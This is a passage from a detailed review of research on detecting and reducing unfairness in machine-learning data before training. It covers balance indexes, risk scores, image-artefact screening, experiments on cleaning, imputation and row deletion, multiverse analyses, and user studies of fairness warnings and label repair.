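| Gini index | 0.4 | 11.3% |
| Imbalance ratio (smaller group / larger group) | 0.15 | 13.0% |
| Simpson index | 0.3 | 13.3% |

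The last column follows from the formulas. With two groups, all four measures depend only on the smaller group's share, so they are the same measure on different scales. In effect, the advice is to worry when one sex makes up less than 11% to 13% of the data. The Adult data is 33% women, well above that range, yet models trained on it show large disparities.

The link between balance and disparities was also much weaker in the two largest datasets, which had 30,000 rows or more, and was absent there for demographic parity. The other three datasets had between 395 and 1,000 rows, and measurement error may explain part of the link in them. At the most extreme level of imbalance, the rarer sex made up about 1% of the table, or around three people in a test set of 300. If a model approves half of all applicants regardless of sex, an approval rate measured on three people will be off by 25 points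 on average. In the Adult data, the same level leaves about 98 people of the rarer sex in the test set, and the average error is 4 points.

In a doctoral thesis, Mecati reports that balance measures also helped detect unfairness for combined attributes, but that the results depended on the index. With more than two groups, the indexes can disagree about which table is better balanced, so the choice of index matters more.

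### Comparing people with the same features

Vasquez and colleagues designed a data-side measure that can detect the problem in the steady-job table. For people with a given set of features *x*, the risk score is

risk(*x*) = |share of favourable labels in one group − share of favourable labels in the other|.

Among the lender's applicants with steady jobs, 90% of group A and 60% of group B repaid, so the risk is 0.30. A model that approves all of them misclassifies 10% of A and 40% of B, while one that refuses them all misclassifies 90% of A and 60% of B. The error rates differ by 30 points in both cases. The researchers prove that this holds generally, provided the model ignores group membership and always gives the same answer for the same features.

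For the whole population, they prove an upper limit:

difference in error rates ≤ average risk + distance between the groups' feature distributions.

The average gives each group equal weight, and the distance is 0 if the groups have identical mixes of features and 1 if their features don't overlap. Low risk scores are therefore reassuring only if the groups also have similar features. High scores don't guarantee a large overall difference, because a model may make more errors on A in one part of the data and more on B in another.

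Few real tables contain enough people with identical features, so the researchers' algorithm, FORESEE, trains many decision trees on random subsets of the data. Each tree sorts similar people into small sets called leaves. FORESEE compares the groups' error rates within each leaf and averages the differences over all the trees. If a leaf contains only one group, FORESEE makes a pessimistic assumption about the other group's errors. A high score may therefore mean that the data contain nobody comparable from the other group.

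The researchers tested the scores on Adult income, COMPAS and the records of 4,706 university students, some of whom dropped out. They split people into high-risk and low-risk sets and measured three kinds of disparity for four types of model. In 34 of 36 comparisons, the disparity was larger in the high-risk set. With a random forest on the Adult data, for example, the equal opportunity difference was 24.6 points among high-risk people and 2.6 among low-risk people.

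Some of this success follows from how the risk score is defined. If almost nobody with certain features has a high income, the shares in both groups are close to zero and the risk score should be low. A model will also predict low incomes for nearly all of these people, so any demographic parity difference will be small.

The scores are also hard to compare between datasets. After inspecting the score distributions, the researchers set the cut-off for high risk at 0.5 for Adult and COMPAS and at 0.06 for the student dataset. Nearly everyone in COMPAS scored above about 0.4, so a cut-off of 0.06 would have marked nearly all of them as high risk.

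Vasquez and colleagues then removed high-risk people from both the training and test data, and the random forest's equal opportunity difference on Adult fell from 20.0 points to 2.4. But removing them from the test data alone reduced it to 2.6, so almost all of the improvement came from no longer measuring the model on the people it served worst. Excluding these people may be useful if human staff take over their cases, but the result is little evidence that deleting the training rows made the model fairer.

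### Shortcuts in medical images

A neural network may detect attributes such as the hospital or the patient's skin tone in an image and use them as shortcuts, even though they are not given as separate inputs. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) screens for this with two measures. Utility is the amount of information an attribute gives about the label. Detectability is how well a network can recognise the attribute in an image, beyond what it could infer from the label.

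The second measure needs this correction for the label. Suppose a ruler appears in 80% of images of malignant skin lesions and 20% of images of benign ones. A network that recognises malignancy perfectly could predict with 80% accuracy whether a ruler is present, without detecting the ruler itself. The researchers demonstrated the problem by giving images made-up tags that were more common for malignant lesions, without changing the images. Networks predicted these tags well above chance, but the tags were undetectable by the corrected measure.

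For the main experiment, they added artefacts such as noise and JPEG compression to a collection of 7,387 skin lesion images, more often to those showing malignant lesions. They trained models to recognise malignancy and tested them on images in which the artefacts appeared only on benign lesions. The resulting drop in AUC shows how much a model relied on the artefact. They trained hundreds of models across all their experiments.

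The screening marked 32 of 36 combinations of artefact and association strength as detectable. The other four all involved light compression, which had a negligible effect on the models. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones usually caused larger drops in AUC. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was between 0.72 and 0.80, so in roughly 86% to 90% of pairs, the more detectable artefact caused the larger drop.

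This is a much closer link than Shome and colleagues found, though for an easier problem. The researchers controlled the artefacts and could compare images that differed only in the artefact. They also measured reliance on an artefact, not a difference between groups of patients. When they screened the collection's real attributes, the source of the image ranked as the greatest concern, followed by skin tone, rulers and ink markings. They didn't test whether models relied on these attributes in that order, and they left age and sex out of the ranking because both are clinically relevant to skin cancer.

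### Learning from many datasets

The studies so far require the auditor to name a group or attribute. Dai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Discriminatory Bias in Classification Datasets*, try to warn of bias in a whole dataset without naming either. They generated synthetic tables of 2,000 to 20,000 rows and planted biased regions, defined by ranges of feature values. They described each table with 51 numbers, including the complexity measures from the previous section, and trained several types of model to predict three bias scores from these numbers.

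Dai and colleagues conclude that dataset-level numbers can serve as an easily computed warning of bias. Their baseline always predicted the mean score. They present the errors as charts in their supplement and report that six ways of measuring error led to the same conclusions. No single number was essential, since dropping the most important one raised the error by only 0.3% for one bias score and 1.2% for another. Predictions of the second score relied mainly on a number that probably stands in for how many possible labels the task has. If so, those predictions may reflect the type of task more than bias.

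A warning that ignores group membership can suggest that a model will serve some people badly, but it cannot, even in principle, show how the model will treat women or older applicants. If someone reassigned the 2,000 applicants in the steady-job table to two groups at random, the disparity would almost vanish, but every number computed without the group column would stay the same.

*Towards Early Detection of Algorithmic Bias from Dataset's Bias Symptoms* uses 24 datasets to study "bias symptoms", structural features of a dataset that might reveal, before training, which variables will lead to high bias. D'Aloisio's doctoral thesis, *Engineering Fair and Efficient Learning-Based Software Systems*, includes this work and describes tests for demographic parity, equal opportunity and average odds (which combines differences in true and false positive rates). It also describes tests of whether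 the results depend on the type of model.

In this kind of design, researchers need to hold out whole datasets to test a detector fairly, because one dataset can supply several variables that have much in common. Even then, 24 datasets give only an imprecise estimate of accuracy. A detector that is right on 18 of them has a measured accuracy of 75%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 88%.

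The table compares these studies with the test of complexity gaps by Suárez Ferreira and colleagues.

| Study | What it tries to predict | Datasets | Test or result | Unseen datasets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shome and colleagues | Differences in approval rates | 5 | Rank correlations of −0.21 to 0.71 with 60% samples | No |
| Rodrigues and Recamonde-Mendoza | Differences in accuracy | 4 | Rank correlation of 0.68 over seven original pairs | No |
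| Mecati and colleagues | Five kinds of disparity | 5 | Link mainly in the three small datasets | No |
| Vasquez and colleagues | Disparities among high-risk people | 3 | Larger than among low-risk people in 34 of 36 comparisons | No |
| Pavlak and colleagues | Reliance on image artefacts | 1 | About 86% to 90% of pairs in the right order | No |
| Dai and colleagues | Three bias scores | Many synthetic | Comparison with guessing the mean | The aim of the method |
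| *Towards Early Detection of Algorithmic Bias from Dataset's Bias Symptoms* | Three kinds of disparity | 24 | Correlation and early-detection tests | The aim of the method |
| Suárez Ferreira and colleagues | Unfair or fair model | 30 | C2 right on 24 for demographic parity and 21 for equal opportunity | Yes, with rules from synthetic data |

These studies are not fully independent because they share datasets. The studies by Shome, Mecati and Vasquez and their colleagues all use the Adult income data. Shome's and Mecati's also both use the German credit data, and Shome's and Vasquez's both use COMPAS. A measure that happens to suit these few datasets could look reliable in several papers and still fail on a hospital's or bank's own records.

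## Experiments on cleaning, imputation and row removal

A lender needs evidence from controlled experiments to decide whether to delete applicants with missing incomes or fill in the missing values, because a correlation between data and disparities doesn't show the effect of either choice. In the experiments researchers have run, most changes to a single step had little or no detectable effect on disparities. When a change did have an effect, it helped in some cases and did harm in others, and which it did often depended on the fairness measure.

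### Which groups have more errors

Guha and colleagues studied automated cleaning on five datasets: Adult income, a newer census dataset that other researchers proposed as its replacement, two sets of credit records, and data on heart disease in 70,000 patients. They looked for three kinds of error:

- missing values
- outliers, such as numbers more than three standard deviations from the column's mean
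- suspected label errors, which a program called cleanlab finds with the help of a simple trial model

Missing values were more common in the disadvantaged groups (women, non-White people and younger people). Of the 17 columns in which the rate of missing values differed between groups, 14 had a higher rate in the disadvantaged group. These columns are not independent, because people in the Adult data with no recorded type of employer usually have no recorded occupation either.

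The other errors showed no such pattern. The group with more outliers varied with the dataset and the detection rule, and cleanlab flagged possible label errors more often in the privileged group in most comparisons. Even when groups have similar error rates, the errors can benefit one group more. In the heart data, 57.7% of men's suspected label errors were wrongly favourable labels, compared with 52.2% of women's.

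All of these errors except the missing values are only suspected. Nobody has a corrected version of the five datasets, and making one would require bank records or medical files. An income far above the mean may be a typing error or a real high income. Cleaning that relies on a detector that flags unusual people could therefore alter accurate records, perhaps more often in one group than in another.

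### What the repairs did to the models

For each combination of dataset, error type, cleaning technique and model type, Guha and colleagues did the following:

1. They drew a sample of up to 15,000 records and split it into training and test data.
2. They repaired the flagged values. For missing numbers they used the column's mean or its commonest value, and for missing categories the commonest value or a constant. They replaced outliers with typical values, and reversed suspicious labels in the training data only.
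3. They trained five models on the repaired data and compared them with models trained on unrepaired data.
4. They repeated this 20 times, which gave 100 models per combination and 26,400 in total.

Most models can't run on data with gaps, so the researchers couldn't leave missing values untouched in the "unrepaired" version. They instead deleted incomplete rows from the training data and filled the gaps in the test data. This part of the study therefore compares imputing values with deleting rows.

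The table counts configurations, each of which also specifies a protected attribute and one of two fairness measures, equal opportunity or predictive parity.

| Error repaired | Configurations | Fairness worse | Fairness better | No significant change | Accuracy better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 216 | 51 (23.6%) | 37 (17.1%) | 128 (59.3%) | 49.1% |
| Outliers | 378 | 74 (19.6%) | 31 (8.2%) | 273 (72.2%) | 28.0% |
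| Suspected label errors | 42 | 14 (33.3%) | 10 (23.8%) | 18 (42.9%) | 90.5% |

Guha and colleagues conclude that automated cleaning is more likely to worsen fairness than to improve it, but the evidence is strong only for outliers. If every significant change were equally likely to be for better or worse, a split at least as uneven as 51 to 37 would occur about 17% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 14 to 10 more than half the time. Even these calculations overstate the evidence, because they treat configurations as independent when many share a dataset.

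The tests may also overstate significance. The five models from each split differ only in the random seed for tuning, so they may make nearly the same predictions. If their predictions were identical, counting them as five separate results would more than double the test statistic. The table doesn't distinguish a disparity that grew by half a point from one that grew by ten points.

The effect of cleaning depended heavily on the fairness measure. Cleaning worsened equal opportunity in 32.7% of configurations and improved it in 7.5%, but it worsened predictive parity in only 11% and improved it in 16.9%. A bank that mainly cares about how many of its approved borrowers repay could therefore consider cleaning harmless or helpful, while creditworthy applicants from one group found it harder to get a loan.

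### Finding a harmless technique

Guha and colleagues also grouped their results into 40 cases, each combining one dataset, protected attribute, error type and fairness measure. In 38 cases, at least one technique did not worsen fairness. In 20 cases, at least one technique improved fairness, and in 15, at least one improved both fairness and accuracy.

The first figure is less reassuring than it sounds. The totals imply 18 combinations of technique and model for each missing-value case and 27 for each outlier case. Most combinations did no harm, so there was almost certain to be at least one harmless combination in each of these cases. Label errors had only one technique, reversing the label, so only the type of model could vary.

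A lender would need to know which technique is harmless for its own data, and the study gives only weak evidence. Among the outlier rules, the one based on standard deviations led to 16 improvements in fairness, and the other two led to 11 and 4. Filling missing categories with a constant led to 22 improvements, and using the most common value led to 15. This difference could easily be due to chance, although a constant does preserve the information in a blank, as the theory of missing values predicts. In the newer census data, for instance, a blank occupation can mean that the person is under 18.

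The lender therefore has to train trial models with each technique, measure their disparities, and keep separate data for the final test. Suppose 18 techniques all lead to a true disparity of 10 points, and each measurement has an independent error of about 2 points. The lowest measured disparity will then be about 6.4 points on average, although the technique that produced it is no better than the rest.

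### Taking out one step

Guha's team compared repairs they had chosen themselves. Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, instead examined 37 pipelines from earlier studies, most of them originally from Kaggle, a site where data scientists share code. Like mlwhatif, they ran each pipeline with and without one step, then compared the two models' predictions for the same people. They couldn't simply remove encoders, so they replaced them with one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own yes-or-no column.

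For approvals, the effect of a step on a group is

(people switched to favourable − people switched to unfavourable) / group size.

A step's bias is the difference between its effects on the groups. In one pipeline for German credit records, a step that selects the most useful features switched 1.1% of women and 3.6% of men from good credit to bad. If nobody switched the other way, the step favoured women by 2.5 percentage points.

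A step that is biased by this definition can make the whole pipeline fairer. The pipeline favoured men by 11.7 points without this feature selection and the other preparation step, but favoured women by 0.5 points with both. An auditor who removed every biased step might therefore increase the final disparity.

Biswas and Rajan found that rescaling columns usually had little effect on fairness, while selecting features and resampling rows often had more. Creating new features could also affect fairness. In one pipeline for predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic, extracting titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from passengers' names strongly affected the difference between men and women.

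The effect of a step also depended on the model. The same rescaling step had opposite effects in two German credit pipelines, one using a random forest and the other a nearest-neighbour model. *FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example from 118 firefighters' exam records. Without rescaling, logistic regression's accuracy was often below 50%, while decision trees were unaffected.

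Yang and colleagues had found that the COMPAS filters remove slightly more men than women. Biswas and Rajan measured effects of less than half a percentage point for these filters and took this as confirmation that they cause no unfairness. However, they used race as the protected attribute for this dataset, so the result is little evidence about the difference between men and women.

### Deleting rows or filling the gaps

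Biswas and Rajan report that deleting incomplete rows introduced more bias than imputing the missing values. They attribute this to minority groups having more missing data.

The evidence comparing deletion with imputation comes from four Titanic pipelines. Two deleted the roughly 20% of rows with a missing value, and two filled the gaps with the mean, the median or the most common value. The dataset has only 891 passengers, which leaves about 267 for testing. The pipelines also differed in other steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing deletion or imputation.

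Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Missing Values*, question deletion for a different reason. In all six comparisons, the gap in labels between groups was smaller among people with missing values than among people with complete rows. The first two columns of the table give these gaps in percentage points. The last two give the demographic parity difference of decision trees that can use other variables when a value is missing.

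| Data and attribute | Labels, incomplete rows | Labels, complete rows | Tree trained on all rows | Tree trained on complete rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 3.6 | 10.4 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Adult, sex | 11.2 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 18.9 |
| COMPAS, race | 7.2 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| COMPAS, sex | 2.4 | 11.9 | 13.8 | 13.5 |
| Titanic, class | 27.2 | 31.2 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| Titanic, sex | 47.3 | 54.6 | 66.9 | 64.7 |

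Some of the differences between complete and incomplete rows may be due to chance. Only 314 people in the COMPAS data had missing values, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups of them is at least about 11 percentage points. In the Adult data, high incomes are also rarer among incomplete rows, which leaves less room for a difference between groups. That doesn't fully explain the smaller gap, because the gap is also smaller in relative terms. Schelter and colleagues report that, among people with missing values, about 15% of White people and 10.6% of non-White people have high incomes, a ratio of 0.71. Among complete rows, the ratio is about 0.6.

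Keeping the incomplete rows barely changed the models. The trees trained on all rows had smaller disparities in four of the six cases, but the differences were small compared with the variation between random splits of the data. Trees trained on incomplete rows alone were fairer in every case but less accurate. For COMPAS, their accuracy fell to 55.5%, about what a model would achieve by predicting that nobody reoffends, and a model that has learned so little can easily have a small disparity.

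Martínez-Plumed and colleagues then compared deletion with simple imputation for six types of model. Imputation generally improved accuracy, but more accurate models tended to have larger disparities. Random forests were the main exception. Imputation made them more accurate without increasing their disparities, and sometimes reduced those disparities. The researchers recommend keeping incomplete rows because this gives a team more trade-offs to choose from, which is a weaker claim than saying that imputation is fairer.

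Schelter and colleagues found that imputing missing values in the Adult data, instead of deleting the incomplete rows, did not significantly change disparate impact by race. They tested logistic regression and decision trees with two imputation methods. One filled each gap with the most common value, and the other trained a neural network to predict the missing value from the other columns. The two methods were about equally accurate.

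The models were more accurate for people with missing values than for people without. This doesn't show that the missing values were imputed well, because only 14% of people with missing values had high incomes, compared with 24% of the others. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right for 86% of the first group and 76% of the second.

The four comparisons of deletion and imputation come out as follows.

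| Study | Data with missing values | Disparity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and Rajan | Titanic | Approvals and errors | Deletion worse, but across different pipelines |
| Martínez-Plumed and colleagues | Adult, COMPAS, Titanic | Approvals | Mixed, with imputation usually more accurate |
| Schelter and colleagues | Adult | Approvals | No significant difference |
| Guha and colleagues | Two census and two credit datasets | Errors | Imputation worse in 51 configurations, better in 37 |

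The results conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest. Deletion probably matters little in the Adult data because it removes only 7.4% of rows. By the counts in *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes, 2019), deleting the incomplete rows from the training part of that dataset reduced women's share from 33.1% to 32.4%. The labels became slightly less equal when measured by the difference in high-income rates between men and women, which grew from 19.6 to 20.0 percentage points, but slightly more equal when measured by the ratio of women's rate to men's, which rose from 0.358 to 0.362.

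None of this shows that deletion is safe when it removes much more of one group than another, as in the example of the lender who lost 30% of group B. Experiments on naturally incomplete data cover only the patterns of missing values found in a few public datasets. Researchers can test more patterns by deleting values themselves, but the results may not carry over to real gaps. Guha and colleagues make this objection to several earlier studies, including *Impact of Imputation Strategies on Fairness in Machine Learning* by Caton, Malisetty and Haas (2022).

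In *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) try to make artificial gaps more realistic. Their test suite can combine several causes of missing values in one dataset and change the pattern between training and testing, as might happen if a lender made income a compulsory question on its form after training a model. Across 29,736 pipelines, no imputation method was best everywhere, and the choice involved trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and the stability of predictions. This extends the finding by Guha's team to many more patterns of missing data, and still leaves lenders without a default method.

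### Balancing the rows

Engineers also delete complete rows when they undersample, randomly removing records from the larger classes until all classes are the same size. Valentim and colleagues tested three versions, which balanced the labels, the protected groups, or every combination of the two. They used the Adult data, grouped by sex, and German credit records, grouped by age.

Balancing the combinations makes base rates equal, so comparing labels across groups reveals no difference in the training data. It also discards most of the data. The Adult training file contains 1,179 high-earning women, so keeping that many people from each of the four combinations would leave about 4,700 of 32,561. Models trained on the balanced data still produced disparities, as with the balanced health data in the previous section, and these were about as large as when the researchers had balanced only the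 protected groups.

Valentim and colleagues also tried deleting the column for sex or age. This usually reduced disparities, but sometimes increased them when the combinations had already been balanced. They suspect that other columns reveal the missing attribute, though they didn't test this. It is also possible that a model given the sex or age column can use it to correct for those other columns.

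Balancing only the labels is common because it helps models recognise a rare class. On the Adult data, it led to the largest disparities as measured by the difference in approval rates, but to smaller disparities than no balancing as measured by their ratio. Both can happen because a model trained on balanced labels approves more people. Suppose a model approves 20% of men and 5% of women before balancing, and 45% of men and 20% of women after. The difference grows from 15 to 25 points, while the ratio improves from 0.25 to 0.44.

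Biswas and Rajan also found that resampling had the largest effects of the steps they compared and increased bias in three of four datasets. Both studies therefore give reason to distrust balancing as a general remedy, though neither shows that it is always harmful.

There is less agreement about encoding. Biswas and Rajan found that replacing categories with arbitrary integers introduced bias in the German credit and Titanic pipelines. One pipeline did this to 667 surnames, which gave the families a meaningless order. Valentim and colleagues found mostly negligible differences between encodings in their Adult experiments. Those experiments can't isolate the effect of encoding, because the version with integers also dropped incomplete rows. Their paper also contradicts itself about which encoding was fairer for German credit.

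### The order of steps

Suppose a table contains records for three men, one with a favourable label, and three women, two with favourable labels. To equalise the groups, an engineer gives the man's favourable record a weight of 4 and leaves the others at 1. Favourable labels now make up 4 of the men's total weight of 6, or 67%, the same as for women. The engineer then discovers that the other two men's records describe the same person and merges them into one record with a weight of 1. The men's share rises to 4 out of 5, or 80%, and the groups are unequal again. If the engineer had merged the records first, a weight of 2 would have equalised the groups.

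Tae, Roh and colleagues (2019), in *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models*, use an example like this to motivate MLClean, a system that removes malicious records and duplicates before it adjusts any weights. They tested both orders on census data, measuring fairness by the ratio between the sexes' approval rates. Weighting before cleaning gave a ratio of 0.375 and accuracy of 78.6%, while weighting after cleaning gave a ratio of 0.684 and accuracy of 78.0%. On German credit data, the ratio rose only from 0.831 to 0.874.

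The census result is large, but the data were unusually damaged. The researchers had added duplicates and malicious records, and the ratio before any cleaning was 0.048, far below the 0.36 in the Adult labels. They call the results preliminary and report no variation between runs. But the reason for the effect is clear from the arithmetic, so an auditor should recheck the groups after the last step even if they were balanced earlier.

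### Running every combination

Because steps interact, an experiment that changes one of them can miss how it behaves alongside other choices. A multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, lists the options for each decision and runs every combination. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied it to a model that predicts which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They varied nine decisions:

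- which protected columns to give the model
- whether to drop small racial groups, or the category "some other race", from the training data
- whether to rescale numbers
- how to group ages
- how to group incomes
- how to encode categories
- which type of model to use
- how to split the data into training and test parts
- where to set the cut-off for a positive prediction

This produced 61,440 combinations. The disparity measure is the larger of two gaps between whichever two racial groups differ most, one in the share of positive cases recognised and the other in the false positive rate. Across the combinations, it ranged from 0 to 1, the widest spread possible. Disparity was only weakly related to accuracy, so a team could often find a combination with a smaller disparity and similar accuracy.

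Not all of these models were useful. The lowest F1 score was 0, so at least one model correctly identified no positive cases. Such a model misses positive cases at the same rate in every group, but only because it misses all of them.

Simson and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in disparity came from each decision and from interactions between decisions. The way they split the data accounted for 37.5%, the cut-off for 8.1%, and the interaction between the two for 31.3%. Every other effect accounted for less than 1%. Dropping racial groups was not among the ten largest effects on its own, although one option for doing so removed 27% of the training data.

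The split's large effect is surprising, since splitting the data doesn't change anyone's record. The split was either purely random or gave both parts the same mix of labels, races or both. A likely reason is that some racial groups were tiny, the smallest making up about 0.01% of the data. With so few positive cases in a group, a single prediction can determine the whole score. If so, much of the spread reflects the difficulty of measuring disparities in very small groups rather than real differences in how the models treat people.

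A second experiment supports this interpretation. Simson and colleagues kept each model fixed and evaluated it in 28 ways, for example by merging all minority groups into one, leaving small groups out of the test data, or testing it only on people in Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the score varied by at least 0.9. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 under the original evaluation and 0, a perfect score, under another. A company could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair by choosing a favorable evaluation.

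The multiverse analysis didn't include imputation, so it can't be used to rank the handling of missing values against the other decisions. But it does give reason to interpret the small effects in the earlier experiments carefully. A team that changes its test groups while comparing two imputation methods could easily mistake the effect of the new groups for an effect of imputation. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* similarly warns that different ways of removing outliers or splitting data can substantially change reported results, though its own experiments test fairness repairs, not ordinary cleaning.

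The spread might also be smaller with better-tuned models. Simson and colleagues used default settings. Schelter and colleagues found in 1,344 runs on German credit data that tuning often made models more accurate and their disparities less variable.

A team can find the decisions that matter most without running all 61,440 combinations. When Simson and colleagues repeated their analysis on random samples of 1%, or about 600 models, the estimated importance of the decisions correlated at 0.996 with the full result. That figure mainly reflects the few large effects. The rank correlation, which gives small effects equal weight, was only 0.53, and reaching 0.94 required 20% of the combinations, or about 12,300 models.

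## Experiments on acting before training

Researchers in the experiments on cleaning and row removal changed a step to measure the effect, whereas an auditor changes a step because an audit found a problem with it. The auditor wants to know whether the change will make the finished model treat people more equally. The best test would randomly assign some teams to run an early audit and others to work as usual, then compare their models. Nobody appears to have published such a trial. The nearest experiments randomised individual engineers and data scientists.

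### Better data, reminders and advice

In the largest experiment, reported in *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine learning engineers to predict people's maths scores from the biographical details on a job application. Most of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded assignment, and 60 were freelancers. The training data came from the OECD's international survey of adult skills. Each engineer's program then predicted scores for 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers had, making 8.2 million predictions in total.

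The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

| Group | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biased sample | None |
| 2 | Representative sample | None |
| 3 | Biased sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| 4 | Biased sample | The reminder, plus a jargon-free paper on correcting for sample selection |

The biased sample contained people who fitted common expectations about who is good at maths. Real employers have a similar problem because they see only how well the people they hire perform.

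The data made the biggest difference. Engineers with the representative sample produced less biased predictions, and Cowgill and colleagues conclude that biased training data cause most of the bias in predictions. About a third of the benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when they had better data, which makes an extra hour of work more productive.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their variance, with little effect on bias. Engineers who understood the technical advice reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their programs did worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The result for engineers who understood the advice is weaker evidence than the rest because understanding wasn't randomly assigned, and they may simply have been better engineers.

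The researchers found no evidence that engineers who were women, belonged to minorities, or scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code.

These results support fixing the data, but they don't show that an audit leads to a fix. The second group received a representative sample without having to do anything. Engineers only learn from an audit that their sample is skewed, so they are closer to the third and fourth groups, though with more specific information than a general reminder.

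### Warnings during the work

Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024), in *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, tested more specific information. Their tool, Retrograde, runs inside JupyterLab, an environment for writing data science code. It traces where data came from, much as mlinspect does, so it can still compute results for each group after a user drops the group column. It warns about protected columns such as race, other columns that correlate with them, values that are missing more often in some groups, and differences between groups in how well a model works.

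The researchers gave 51 data scientists two hours to build a model that approves or refuses loans, using synthetic data. In that data, the lender had approved 60% of White applicants and 13% of Black applicants, and women with approved loans often had no recorded income. The researchers randomly assigned 17 people to see warnings throughout, 17 to see them only near the end, when choosing a final model, and 17 to see none. In the table, a racial gap is the difference between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values.

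| | No warnings | Warnings at the end | Warnings throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used race or gender in the final model | 12 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Deleted all rows with missing values | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| Filled in missing values | 5 of 17 | 6 of 17 | 8 of 17 |
| Average racial gap in F1 score | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Average racial gap in false positive rate | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

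Harrison and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small, but their averages and standard deviations are enough for a rough test. The gap in F1 score was 0.14 smaller (margin of error about 0.08) with warnings throughout than with no warnings. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, even allowing for the ten gaps the researchers measured.

The evidence that early warnings beat late ones is much weaker. The F1 gaps of the early and late groups differed by 0.04, plus or minus about 0.06, and the median gap was 0.22 in both. Timing may have mattered more for the choice of columns, where the split was 5 to 11. A split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if timing made no difference. One participant who saw the warnings late didn't take them fully into account because "they only popped up at the end".

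The F1 scores measure how closely the models matched the lender's past decisions, so a smaller gap in F1 scores doesn't mean that Black applicants got more loans. A model that copied those decisions perfectly would have an F1 score of 1 for every group but would still approve 60% of White applicants and 13% of Black applicants.

The experiment does give a good reason to automate these checks. Nearly all of the 34 people who worked without early warnings counted the missing values, but none looked for patterns in where they occurred. But automatic checks raise false alarms. Retrograde warned about missing values whenever their correlation with a protected column had a p-value of 0.2 or less, so ten comparisons with no real relationship would produce about two warnings.

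*Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied an audit done after training, with 12 data scientists who each had at least five years' experience. Everyone first built a model without help. For a second task, six chosen at random read a short text about bias, and the other six used Aequitas, a toolkit that checks a trained model's predictions.

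The researchers measured the false discovery rate, the share of positive predictions that are wrong, and divided the disadvantaged group's rate by the other group's. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. The ratio fell from 2.45 to 1.18 for people who used Aequitas and from 2.05 to 1.65 for people who used the text, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. Everyone did the unaided task first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but the Aequitas users improved far more with the same practice.

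Aequitas checks only finished models, but using it led people to return to their data. In the unaided task, one of the six people explored how subgroups were distributed in the data, and none revised earlier choices after seeing the results. With Aequitas, four explored subgroups and all six revised earlier choices. Auditing a finished model can therefore lead people to fix earlier steps, at least when going back takes minutes. Going back may be harder for a hospital that has spent a year collecting records.

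### Changing the label

For the care algorithm, changing the label from costs to chronic conditions raised Black patients' share of the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 26.7%. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault after health systems had already started using the algorithm, so their study doesn't show whether an audit before training would have caught it.

They also had a better label to switch to, which employers usually lack, because a company that trains a hiring model on its past decisions has no record of the decisions that fair recruiters would have made. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) got around this with data from an earlier field experiment that sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The résumés were comparable except for the applicant's age, so fair employers would have called back all age groups equally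 often. About 19% of the younger applicants got a callback, compared with 14% of the middle-aged and older ones.

Sariola and colleagues compared two ways of equalising callback rates in the training data. The first is a common one, which deletes older applicants without callbacks at random until the rates match. In the full dataset, this would mean deleting about 29% of them. The second changes labels:

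1. Train a random forest to predict callbacks from the résumé and the applicant's age.
2. For each applicant, predict the chance of a callback as a younger person and as an older person, and take the difference.
3. Find the younger applicant with a callback for whom age made the most difference, and change the label to "no callback".
4. Find an older applicant without a callback whose label should change to "callback", again using the estimated effect of age.
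5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the two groups have equal callback rates.

That takes about 408 changes in each group, or 2% of all labels, by the published counts. The researchers then trained new models and tested them on both original and repaired labels. The table shows the results for random forests. The last column is the younger group's false positive rate minus the older group's, so a positive number means the model favours younger applicants.

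| Training data | Test labels | Difference in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 3.8 points |
| Rows deleted | Original | −3.1 points |
| Rows deleted | Repaired | 4.2 points |
| Labels repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points |

Deleting rows seems to overcorrect and produce a model that slightly favours older people when the model is evaluated on the original labels. On the repaired labels, the same model still favours younger people. The original labels count a younger applicant who got a callback because of age as a correct positive, so a model that repeats this bias looks accurate. Deleting rows leaves those labels in place. With a neural network, the difference on repaired labels was 9.5 points.

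This is a serious problem for an early audit that relies on base rates, because the deletions reduce the difference in label rates to zero and the data passes the audit. The error also grew as the discrimination increased. When the researchers roughly doubled the age gap in callbacks, the random forest trained on the reduced data appeared to favour older applicants by 3.8 points on the original labels, but favoured younger applicants by 13.3 points on repaired labels.

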